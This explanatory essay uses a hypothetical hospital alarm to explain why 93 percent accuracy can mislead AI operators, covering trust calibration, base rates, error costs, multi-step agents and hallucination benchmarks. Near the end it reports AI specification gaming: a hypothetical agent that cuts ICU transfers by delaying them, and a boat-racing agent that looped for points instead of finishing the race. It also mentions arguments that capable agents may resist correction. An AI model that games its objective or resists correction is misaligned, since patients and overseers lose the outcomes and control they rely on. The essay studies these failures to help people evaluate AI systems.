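# Goal alignment between AI systems and their operators, and why 93 percent accuracy may not be enough

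## What the system does, what is measured, and what the operator believes and needs

Goal alignment is the match between what an AI system's behaviour brings about and what its operator intends. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the system to work on a task and relies on it. Goal alignment differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases a system gets right. In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) imagine a system that performs a task at 93 percent accuracy while its operator believes it is performing a different one, or needs a different one done. They write that such a system does not suit that user for that task, and that trust in it will suffer. The 93 percent figure is their illustration, not a finding or a threshold.

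In a hypothetical example, a hospital installs an alarm that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. The software calculates a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results that staff enter in each patient's chart, and the alarm sounds when the score crosses a set level. Before buying it, the hospital tested it on several years of stored records, and in 93 percent of cases its prediction matched what had happened to the patient. The nurses heard that figure at a training session, and by the second month they had concluded for themselves that a patient is safe if the alarm is quiet.

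The system turns charted numbers into a score and sometimes sounds an alarm. If nobody has charted anything since midnight, the score stays where it was at midnight and the alarm stays quiet. The test measured agreement with old records that were complete because every late entry had already been added. The single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed patients and false alarms, a split that depends on how rare deterioration is. The nurses believe that silence means patients are safe. This belief is part of their mental model, the working picture of the system they use to predict what it will do next. They need to know that a patient is getting worse early enough to act, without so many false alarms that they stop responding.

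### Three gaps

The alarm's behaviour may differ from what the test measured, from what the nurses believe, or from what they need. Any of these mismatches can occur alone, but the example has all three, and one contributes to another because the test score led the nurses to their belief.

Sometimes only the measurement is wrong. In some of the stored cases, for example, a doctor may have noticed the patient getting worse and started treatment at once, so the record shows no deterioration. The test counts a warning about that patient as an error, but a nurse would call it a good catch. The alarm is then better than its score of 93 percent, the nurses who work with it know how reliable its warnings are, and patients get help in time.

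Operators can be wrong about what a system does even when its test score accurately reflects its performance. Suppose the hospital wanted the alarm only to detect failing breathing and circulation, and it detects these as often on the ward as it did in the test. The nurses think it would also detect a stroke, but it would not. Any harm would come from a nurse skipping a neurological check because the alarm has not sounded.

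An alarm that performs exactly as tested, and that the nurses understand completely, can still fail to meet their needs. If it sounds ten minutes before a collapse, when anyone in the room can already see it coming, its prediction is correct but helps nobody. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a similar case from outside medicine. A hiker at a fork, with a thunderstorm on the way, consults an AI tool, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

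The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. A hospital can fix a misleading score with a better test and a false belief with training or a clearer display, but none of these will make a late alarm sound sooner.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on for a given task. It is a property of the system, but Razin and Alexander stress that it changes with the user's goals, the surroundings and the level of risk. The same ward alarm may be trustworthy where patients wear continuous monitors but not where staff take vital signs every eight hours.

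Trust is an operator's belief that they can depend on a system when something is at stake. Reliance is what the operator does, such as acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Much of this vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They prefer to call trust an attitude, which comes between a person's beliefs about a machine and their intention to use it. They distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether a person relies on the machine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Razin and Alexander point out that an overloaded operator may also rely on a system without trusting it, simply because they have no capacity left to check it.

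Misuse is relying on a system too much or where its assumptions do not hold, and disuse is relying on it too little. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

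Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but matching on average is not enough. Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. Suppose the alarm is right 99 percent of the time for monitored patients, who fill two thirds of the beds, and 81 percent of the time for the rest, which makes it 93 percent accurate overall. A nurse who trusts it as if it were 93 percent accurate at every bed matches its average accuracy, but trusts it too little at the monitored beds and too much at the others. That nurse lacks boundary awareness, the knowledge of where a system works and where it fails. Testers can examine this knowledge directly.

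Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. An early study they describe, from 1994, defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and the system's reliability, which leaves out users' attitude toward the system. According to Benk and Sokol, studies still link both trust and reliance to the number of times people follow the system's advice. By that measure, a nurse who obeys the alarm out of exhaustion appears to trust it.

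Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that calibration assumes that someone can tell whether the output was correct, and that the goals are fixed before the decision starts. The hiker was right to trust the system about path length, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. They accept that judging a decision by its process is awkward, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also say that calibration still has some use, and it remains a sensible aim for a bounded task like the ward alarm. But it addresses what people believe about a system and leaves open whether the system does anything they need.

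### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three categories. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and competence at the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether people are using it "within the realm of the designers' intent". The scheme is based on research on trust between people, where the corresponding qualities are ability, integrity and benevolence.

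A score of 93 percent measures only performance. People infer from how well a machine performs how it must work, and from that what it must be for. The nurses did this when they inferred from a high score that the system was a general safety monitor. Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis is volatile, and that trust based on understanding the other party's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance.

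Goal alignment concerns the system's purpose, which Lee and See define by what the designers intended. The designers are usually not the operators. Suppose the alarm's makers built it to help the intensive care unit forecast how many beds it would need the next day. The alarm could predict that number very well and still be wrong about which patients will fill the beds, which is all that matters to the nurse at the bedside. Telling the nurses what the designers intended would correct their belief about the alarm's purpose, but they would still lack an alarm suited to bedside care.

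*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, defines trust in terms of the operator's goals. It describes trust as a state that the trustor brings about, in which the trustee has "power over some subset of the trustor's goals" and the trustor believes they could not reach those goals with a better net outcome alone. The paper deliberately leaves open whether this state is an attitude, a belief, a willingness or reliance itself. The definition is therefore too loose to separate trust from reliance, but unlike narrower definitions, it captures the fact that operators hand over goals. The nurses hand over the goal that nobody on the ward gets worse unnoticed, while the alarm only checks a score against a threshold. Razin and Alexander, who adopt a version of the same definition, add that people hand over some goals explicitly and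 merely assume others, sometimes incorrectly.

### Why fitness includes the people

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Department of Defense, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
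3. The humans it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The first two conditions apply only when the system is used correctly. On their own, they would let a vendor defend almost any product by blaming every failure on incorrect use. The requirement that the intended people will in fact use the system correctly prevents this. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its human operator to take decisive action after hours of boredom, which people are very bad at. Even if the car would perform flawlessly with an ideal driver, it cannot be trustworthy, because its actual drivers will not be ideal.

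The same is true on the ward, even if the alarm's manual includes a plain warning that silence doesn't mean a patient is safe. If night staff with too many patients treat silence as an all-clear, the alarm fails Tate's test, though the same software could pass in a unit where nurses examine every patient hourly whether or not it sounds. Fitness for purpose, meaning whether a system does the job well enough with its actual operators in actual conditions, is therefore a property of the system and its people together. Tate's wording refers to the humans the system is *intended* to work with, so the designer must decide who they are. This partly answers the objection that the test blames a product for its customers' failings. He also warns that later changes to training or the interface generally can't rescue a poor design.

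*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, takes a similar position from the user's perspective. Its committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform either member alone only if the humans can predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using the information it provides, and control it in time.

### Two meanings of alignment

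Research on human-AI teams took the phrase "goal alignment" from the study of human teams, where it means that members understand their shared goal and have individual goals that may differ but do not conflict. The same National Academies report says that effective teammates need aligned goals, but also that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". It treats alignment as a kind of coordination that a team has to maintain as tasks and roles change. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) instead uses "alignment" to mean agreement between the AI's output and human judgment. Such agreement builds trust but can also reinforce people's mistakes, so an alarm could be well aligned in this sense and still be useless on the ward.

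In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, intent alignment means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. A system is "trying" to achieve an objective if its behaviour is directed at that objective, whether or not it succeeds. The typical worry is that a capable system will pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result people want, because its developers could train it only on what they could measure.

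The ward alarm has no real aims, so the question of intent barely arises for it. Intent would matter if the hospital replaced the alarm with an AI agent that ordered tests and paged doctors on its own, under instructions to reduce emergency transfers to intensive care. If the agent reduced transfers by delaying them, it would be pursuing the wrong goal. It could also pursue the right goal but page the wrong doctor through incompetence. In both cases, patients would not get the care the hospital intended. Intent misalignment is therefore one cause of a gap between what the system does and what the operator needs, and goal alignment in the operator's sense covers the other causes too. Nurses can also misread an agent that is trying to do exactly what they want, so good intent does not ensure that they understand what it is doing.

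The two uses meet in the operator's intent, including the limits nobody wrote down. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, set the difference out formally. Standard alignment training adjusts a model's policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing outputs, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}(x,y)\right],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the model's output, and $\hat{r}$ an estimate, learned from human ratings, of how much people prefer that output. They would instead maximise

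$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*\left(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}\right)\right],$$

in which the reward at each step $t$ depends on the situation $x_t$, the human's action, the AI's action, and the history $\tau_{<t}$ of everything they have done so far. The change matters because an answer people like now may teach them to rely on the system too much later, while an admission of uncertainty may be less welcome and leave the joint work better off. For a coding assistant, the relevant result is correct, maintainable code under proper human oversight, and the share of suggestions that programmers accept is a poor guide to it. This is a proposal and not yet a method. Nobody has a ready way to measure $r^*$, and the paper ends in a research agenda.

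Agents also make it harder for people to keep their beliefs about a system accurate. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agreement on a particular output no longer secures alignment when an agent revises its plans as it works, and when model updates, new tools or stored memories can change its behavior between sessions. A nurse could know an agent's habits thoroughly in March and be wrong about them in June because the agent had changed.

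## The arithmetic of a 93 percent score

Every case in the hospital's test of its alarm had one of four results.

| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounded** | Hit, or true positive (TP) | False alarm, or false positive (FP) |
| **Alarm stayed silent** | Miss, or false negative (FN) | Correct silence, or true negative (TN) |

Accuracy lumps hits together with correct silences, and misses together with false alarms. Other measures keep them apart:

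$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}\qquad\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. A nurse needs to know this last figure when the alarm goes off because, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's outcome, which nobody at the bedside knows yet.

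One worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10 percent, ADNEX classed 578 of 894 women as high risk, and 414 of them had cancer. Of the 316 it classed as low risk, 20 had cancer. That gives a sensitivity of 95 percent, a specificity of 64 percent, a positive predictive value of 72 percent and an accuracy of only 79 percent. The model is still worth using because missing a cancer does more harm than classing a benign tumour as high risk.

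### Rare events

If 7 percent of patients deteriorate, an alarm that never sounds is 93 percent accurate, because it is right about every patient who stays well. Its sensitivity is zero, and its positive predictive value is undefined because it raises no alarms. The 7 percent figure is realistic, since *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* gives an estimate of 3 to 9 percent for hospital patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns of the same effect in screening for rare conditions, where a model can reach high accuracy by predicting that no patient has the condition.

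On accuracy alone, real early warning scores do worse than an alarm with a cut wire, which never sounds. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the records of 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals. It counted a patient as deteriorating if, within 24 hours of a reading, the patient died on the ward or went from there to intensive care. This happened in 4.6 percent of stays. The share of readings that came before a deterioration was lower, because a computer recalculates the scores many times during a stay and most readings come from patients who will not deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The published rates imply that this share was about 1.1 percent. It is the base rate, meaning how common the thing to be detected is among the cases, and the accuracy column below is calculated from it. The other figures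 for the three scores are from the study, at its moderate-risk setting.

| Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were real | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, a machine-learning model | 52% | 97% | 17% | 97% |
| NEWS, a simple points score | 52% | 95% | 10% | 94% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score | 51% | 92% | 6% | 91% |
| An alarm that never sounds | 0% | 100% | none | 99% |

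The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) comes closest to the hypothetical 93 percent. After nine in ten of its warnings at this setting, the patient did not deteriorate within a day.

A much better alarm would have the same trouble. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 93 percent, so that its accuracy is 93 percent whatever the base rate. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1 percent deteriorate, it sounds for 93 of the 100 who get worse. It also sounds for 7 percent of the 9,900 who do not, which adds 693 false alarms. Only 93 of its 786 alarms are real, about 12 percent. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate,

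$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

Changing nothing but the patients gives these results:

| Patients who deteriorate | Accuracy | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 12% |
| 7 in 100 | 93% | 50% |
| 50 in 100 | 93% | 93% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of sick and well patients will therefore see 93 percent of alarms confirmed, but a hospital that installs the same software on an ordinary ward may see 12 percent confirmed. At a base rate of 1 percent, the developer would have to raise specificity from 93 to about 99 percent, without losing sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be real.

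The alarm's silence is informative, even though the nurses' faith in it is misplaced. Of the 10,000 patients, the alarm stays quiet for 9,214, and only 7 of those deteriorate, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. Much of that reassurance comes from the base rate, though, since an alarm with a cut wire would be silent for all 10,000 patients and correct for 99 percent of them.

Published figures for eCART also vary between sets of records. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 9 percent of eCART's moderate-risk warnings were correct, compared with 17 percent in Edelson and colleagues' hospitals, at nearly the same sensitivity. Rarer deterioration or lower specificity could explain the lower figure. The score also ranked patients less well in the records that produced it, so rarer deterioration is probably not the whole explanation.

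### What the errors cost

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. One alarm misses 70 of them and gives no false alarms. Another catches all 100 but gives 70 false alarms. Both make 70 errors, so both are 93 percent accurate. If a miss causes 100 units of harm and a false alarm causes 1, the first alarm causes 7,000 units of harm and the second causes 70.

With those prices, an alarm that sounded for every patient would be 10 percent accurate and cost 900, far less than 7,000. That assumes nurses would keep answering it at the same cost each time, but Edelson and colleagues expect staff to ignore tools with high false alarm rates.

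The prices also determine when an alarm ought to sound. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient is deteriorating, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of $pC_M$, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$. Sounding it is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If missing a case is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the alarm should sound for any patient whose risk is above about 1 percent, even though most of those alarms will be false.

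For ADNEX, the choice is between conservative and more extensive surgery. A threshold of 10 percent means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent reasonable, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer at the low end and one and a half at the high end. Doctors could agree on everything the model does and still differ more than tenfold in how they weigh an unnecessary extensive operation against an undertreated cancer.

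At nine to one, the sum for the 894 women is short. ADNEX's 164 false positives cost 164 and its 20 missed cancers cost 180, for a total of 344. Extensive surgery for everyone would cost 460, and conservative surgery for everyone would cost 3,906. The 79 percent accurate model beats both policies, though it beats extensive surgery for all by much less than its other scores might lead one to expect. Van Calster and colleagues make the comparison with net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives at the price implied by the threshold $t$:

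$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. This comes to 0.44 for ADNEX, about 0.43 for extensive surgery for everyone and zero for conservative surgery for everyone. ADNEX did better than both policies at every threshold from 5 to 40 percent.

The right balance depends on how the output is used. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye care, says that a tool for monitoring patients can favour sensitivity, but one that recommends surgery needs a far higher positive predictive value. ADNEX's low threshold for a major operation is consistent with this, because the women in that study were all going to have surgery anyway and the model only helped to choose which kind.

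### Subgroups

An alarm that is right for 99 percent of patients in nine tenths of the beds and for 39 percent in the rest is right for 93 percent overall:

$$0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.39=0.93.$$

In 1,000 patients, the alarm makes 9 errors among the 900 it suits and 61 among the other 100, who might be patients whose charts staff update late. For those 100, the alarm is less accurate than a coin toss, and a nurse who did the opposite of what it indicated would be right 61 percent of the time. She can do this only if she knows which patients they are.

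The average also depends on the mix of patients. If the hospital moves the alarm to a unit where half the patients are from the group for which it works poorly, the alarm's accuracy drops to 69 percent with no change to the software.

Edelson and colleagues' results vary less by hospital, but most of the scores they tested did worst where deterioration was most common. They measured each score's AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen case of deterioration gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, with a range from 0.86 at one hospital to 0.73 at another. The hospital with 0.73 had the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. Five of the six scores had their worst result there, including eCART, which fell only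 to 0.87. An operator at that hospital who relied on the overall figures would expect too much of nearly all the scores.

### Tasks with many steps

Accuracy per step can be a poor guide to whether a whole task succeeds. Suppose an AI agent arranges a patient's transfer in ten steps, such as reading the chart, ordering a test and paging the right doctor. It gets each step right 93 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is

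$$0.93^{10}\approx0.48.$$

With 20 steps, the chance that all of them succeed is 23 percent. For the ten-step transfer to succeed 93 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.3 percent of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If every failure falls on the same difficult 7 percent of patients, 93 percent of transfers succeed. If each of the ten steps fails for a different 7 percent of patients, only 30 percent succeed. The per-step score is the same in both cases, so a hospital has to test whole transfers to find out how many succeed.

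The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a clerk corrects four out of five errors as they occur, the effective success rate per step rises to 98.6 percent, and about 87 percent of transfers succeed.

Repetition affects alarms too, because a computer scores each patient repeatedly. At the moderate-risk setting in Edelson and colleagues' study, only 6 percent of NEWS readings were high enough to trigger an alert, but 32 percent of patients' stays had at least one. Counting by stay also raised sensitivity, from 52 percent of the readings that came before a deterioration to 84 percent of the stays that included one. A vendor could truthfully quote either the per-reading figures or the per-stay figures.

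### Small tests

The hospital used several years of records, but many tests are smaller. If a system gets 93 of 100 cases right, its true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower. One standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 93 right out of 100, it runs from about 86 to 97 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in roughly 95 of every 100 tests. With 930 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 91 and 94 percent.

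Small tests also make it easier to get a high score by trying many systems. A system whose true accuracy is 90 percent has about a one in five chance of getting at least 93 out of 100. If a developer tried 20 such systems on separate tests of 100 cases, at least one would almost certainly score that high.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy because it depends only on the patients who deteriorate. If 7 of the 100 patients deteriorate, and the alarm catches 6, misses 1 and gives 6 false alarms, its accuracy is 93 percent. Its measured sensitivity is 86 percent, with an interval from 49 to 97 percent. The hospital would know the alarm's accuracy fairly well but have almost no idea whether it misses one deteriorating patient in 30 or one in two.

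These ranges account only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. They assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the alarm will be used on. Testing on a million complete charts would give a very narrow interval, but it would still be the wrong one for a ward where staff fill in the charts late.

### Confidence and abstention

Many systems attach a probability to each output. Such a system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk of deteriorating, 20 in 100 should deteriorate. This differs from calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, which is a property of the person using the probabilities.

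A model can rank patients well and still give bad probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's estimates by 100 would not change its AUROC, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. ADNEX's actual errors were milder, and the study found 23 percent more cancers than the model's probabilities implied. Overconfidence is the more familiar fault, and the US Air Force found it in a target recogniser.

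When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities with a standard statistical adjustment, its accuracy fell. The adjustment put more women above the 10 percent threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. That can be a good trade if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, but accuracy counts the two errors equally. A hospital that chose between the two versions on accuracy would have picked the one with the worse probabilities.

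A system that is right 93 percent of the time and reports 93 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. For that, the confidence levels have to be accurate and also differ from case to case.

When they do, the system can abstain. Suppose an alarm is 99 percent accurate on 700 patients and 79 percent accurate on 300 whose readings are ambiguous. Overall it is 93 percent accurate, with 7 errors in the large group and 63 in the small one. If its confidence separates the two groups, it can pass the 300 to a nurse. If she judges 95 percent of them correctly, the total falls from 70 errors to 22, but she has to make 300 assessments. These patients are probably hard for nurses to assess as well, so she may be less accurate than usual, but any accuracy above 79 percent reduces the number of errors.

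How confident a system should be before it answers again depends on costs. Score a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as $-k$ and an abstention as 0. Answering is worth it when $p-k(1-p)>0$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, or equivalently when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

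### How often leading models guess

Two chatbots could each answer 93 of 100 questions correctly, with one inventing answers to the remaining seven and the other admitting it doesn't know. Accuracy does not distinguish them, but the test of factual recall introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does. The test, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

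The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50 percent therefore means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, which may be a small part of the whole test. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

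| Model | Developer | Effort | Published in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 28 October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 28 October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November | 59% |

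The rate depends on the model's settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4 percent at medium effort instead of 11. Artificial Analysis calls all of this guessing, but some wrong answers may come from false information that the model absorbed in training. Lucky guesses, meanwhile, count as knowledge.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8 percent, and a program that declined every question would score zero. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest net score, 67. It answers 79 percent of questions correctly, so it must answer about 12 percent incorrectly, and its hallucination rate must be above 50 percent.

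Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets only 58 percent of questions right, but it gets just 5 percent or so wrong. Fable gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions and about 7 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does the operator roughly three times as much harm as a right one does good. A quiz team would therefore do better with Fable, while a pharmacist who would act on the answer without looking it up might be safer with Carbon.

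The leading models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the current one is harder.

### When 93 percent is ample

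A score of 93 percent can be more than good enough. If a scanner reads 93 percent of patients' wristbands on the first attempt and beeps when it fails, the nurse can scan again. If the attempts are independent, she needs an average of 1.08 scans per patient. The errors do little harm because she learns of them at once and the scanner never gives a wrong name.

Checking does not have to be free. Suppose a clerk spends two minutes sorting each referral letter to the right department and gets 98 percent right. Software does it in no time worth counting and gets 93 percent right. Let $h$ and $s$ be the cost per letter of the clerk and the software, $e_h$ and $e_s$ their error rates, and $C$ the cost of putting an error right. The software is cheaper overall when

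$$s+e_sC<h+e_hC.$$

Since the software makes more errors, this means

$$C<\frac{h-s}{e_s-e_h}=\frac{2}{0.07-0.02}=40\text{ minutes}.$$

If the receiving department can return a stray letter in five minutes, the hospital should use the software even though the clerk is more accurate. But if one letter in a thousand is an urgent cancer referral that sits in the wrong tray for a month, the average error may be far worse than losing 40 minutes, and the clerk should keep the job, or at least keep handling the urgent letters.

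Replacing something worse is easier to justify. If the existing method is 85 percent accurate, with the same mix of errors and the same running costs, a 93 percent system removes more than half of the mistakes. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians reading AI studies, makes the comparator one of its seven questions: the current standard of care, an older score or nothing at all. When the mix of errors differs, the comparison has to price misses and false alarms separately. If a new alarm makes $\Delta M$ more misses and $\Delta F$ fewer false alarms than the old one, and running costs are equal, it is worth having when

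$$\Delta M\times C_M<\Delta F\times C_F.$$

Hospitals often already use NEWS, an early warning score that staff can work out without a computer. In Edelson and colleagues' counts by hospital stay, at the moderate-risk setting, eCART caught 66 fewer of the 16,693 stays with a deterioration than NEWS did, but it gave false alarms in about 41,500 fewer stays. By the formula, eCART is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 630 times as bad as a false alarm. The Epic Deterioration Index caught 370 fewer deteriorations than NEWS and gave false alarms in about 6,500 more stays, so at this setting it is worse than NEWS however the two errors are weighted.

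The counts don't include timing. The typical first warning came 31 hours before the deterioration with NEWS and 22 hours before with eCART, which might matter to a ward that needs a day to find an intensive care bed. The study's affiliations also include AgileMD, which sells eCART. The study compared the scores on stored records and did not compare nurses using one score with nurses using the other. The eye-care review asks for results from people alone, AI alone and the two together, because patients get the combination.

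## Experiments on models: good scores from the wrong cue or the wrong goal

Accuracy counts a right answer as right however the system reached it. The test records the same hit whether the hospital's alarm sounds because a patient's breathing is failing or because a worried nurse has just ordered an urgent blood test. In the stored records, the two may almost always occur together. On the ward, one will sometimes occur without the other, for example on a night when the nurse is too busy to order the test.

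### How training produces a shortcut

The hospital wants to know which patients are getting worse, but its records don't include that, so the developers train the alarm to predict something they do include, such as whether the patient died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. This proxy is wrong about some patients. A patient who needed intensive care but never got a bed looks in the data like one who stayed well. A health-care algorithm that used spending on patients as a proxy for their medical need had a similar flaw.

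Training then adjusts the alarm's internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, but it doesn't specify which information the alarm should use. If urgent blood tests nearly always come before a transfer, then a rule based on vital signs and a rule based on blood-test orders both fit the records. The second rule is a shortcut, which scores well without doing the intended task. Which rule the alarm ends up with depends partly on which is easier to learn. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites research showing that deep learning favours simple features. It gives the example of a vision model that associated insects with the foliage behind them and failed when insects appeared elsewhere.

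Testing often misses the problem because developers usually set aside part of the same data as the test. Any accident in the training records is then in the test records too. If two rules $f$ and $g$ give different answers in a share $d$ of the test cases, their accuracies cannot differ by more than that share:

$$\left|\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(g)\right|\le P\left(f(x)\ne g(x)\right)=d.$$

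Suppose the vital-signs rule is 93 percent accurate and the two rules disagree on 2 percent of the stored cases. The blood-test rule then scores between 91 and 95 percent, so it may look better. If the rules disagree on 30 percent of patients on a short-staffed ward, the blood-test rule's accuracy there could be as low as 63 percent, even if the vital-signs rule is still 93 percent accurate.

Maier and colleagues use a standard decomposition to argue that training practically never delivers exactly what its objective asks for. Let $L$ be the error on real cases, $f^*$ the best possible rule, $f_c$ the best rule that the model is able to represent, $f_e$ the representable rule that best fits the training data, and $\hat f$ the rule that training actually produces. Then

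$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_e)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(f_e)-L(f_c)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_c)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

The blood-test shortcut belongs mainly to the middle term, because it comes from records in which the cue and the outcome happened to coincide. The paper treats all three terms as at least zero, but the optimisation term can be negative, since a model whose training stops early can do better on new cases than one that fits the training data perfectly. The paper's conclusion still holds, but it is modest, because a single misclassified image is enough to show that a model does not fully satisfy its objective. Most operators can tolerate one such error.

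The paper goes further and argues that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise hard for it, and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen. But the argument that people could lose control of such systems also depends on the claim that capable agents will tend to resist correction, which some researchers dispute.

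### Flawed objectives and wrong goals

In specification gaming, the objective itself is flawed, and the system scores well on it in a way its designers did not want. The hospital agent that reduced emergency transfers by delaying them would be an example. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a real one. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

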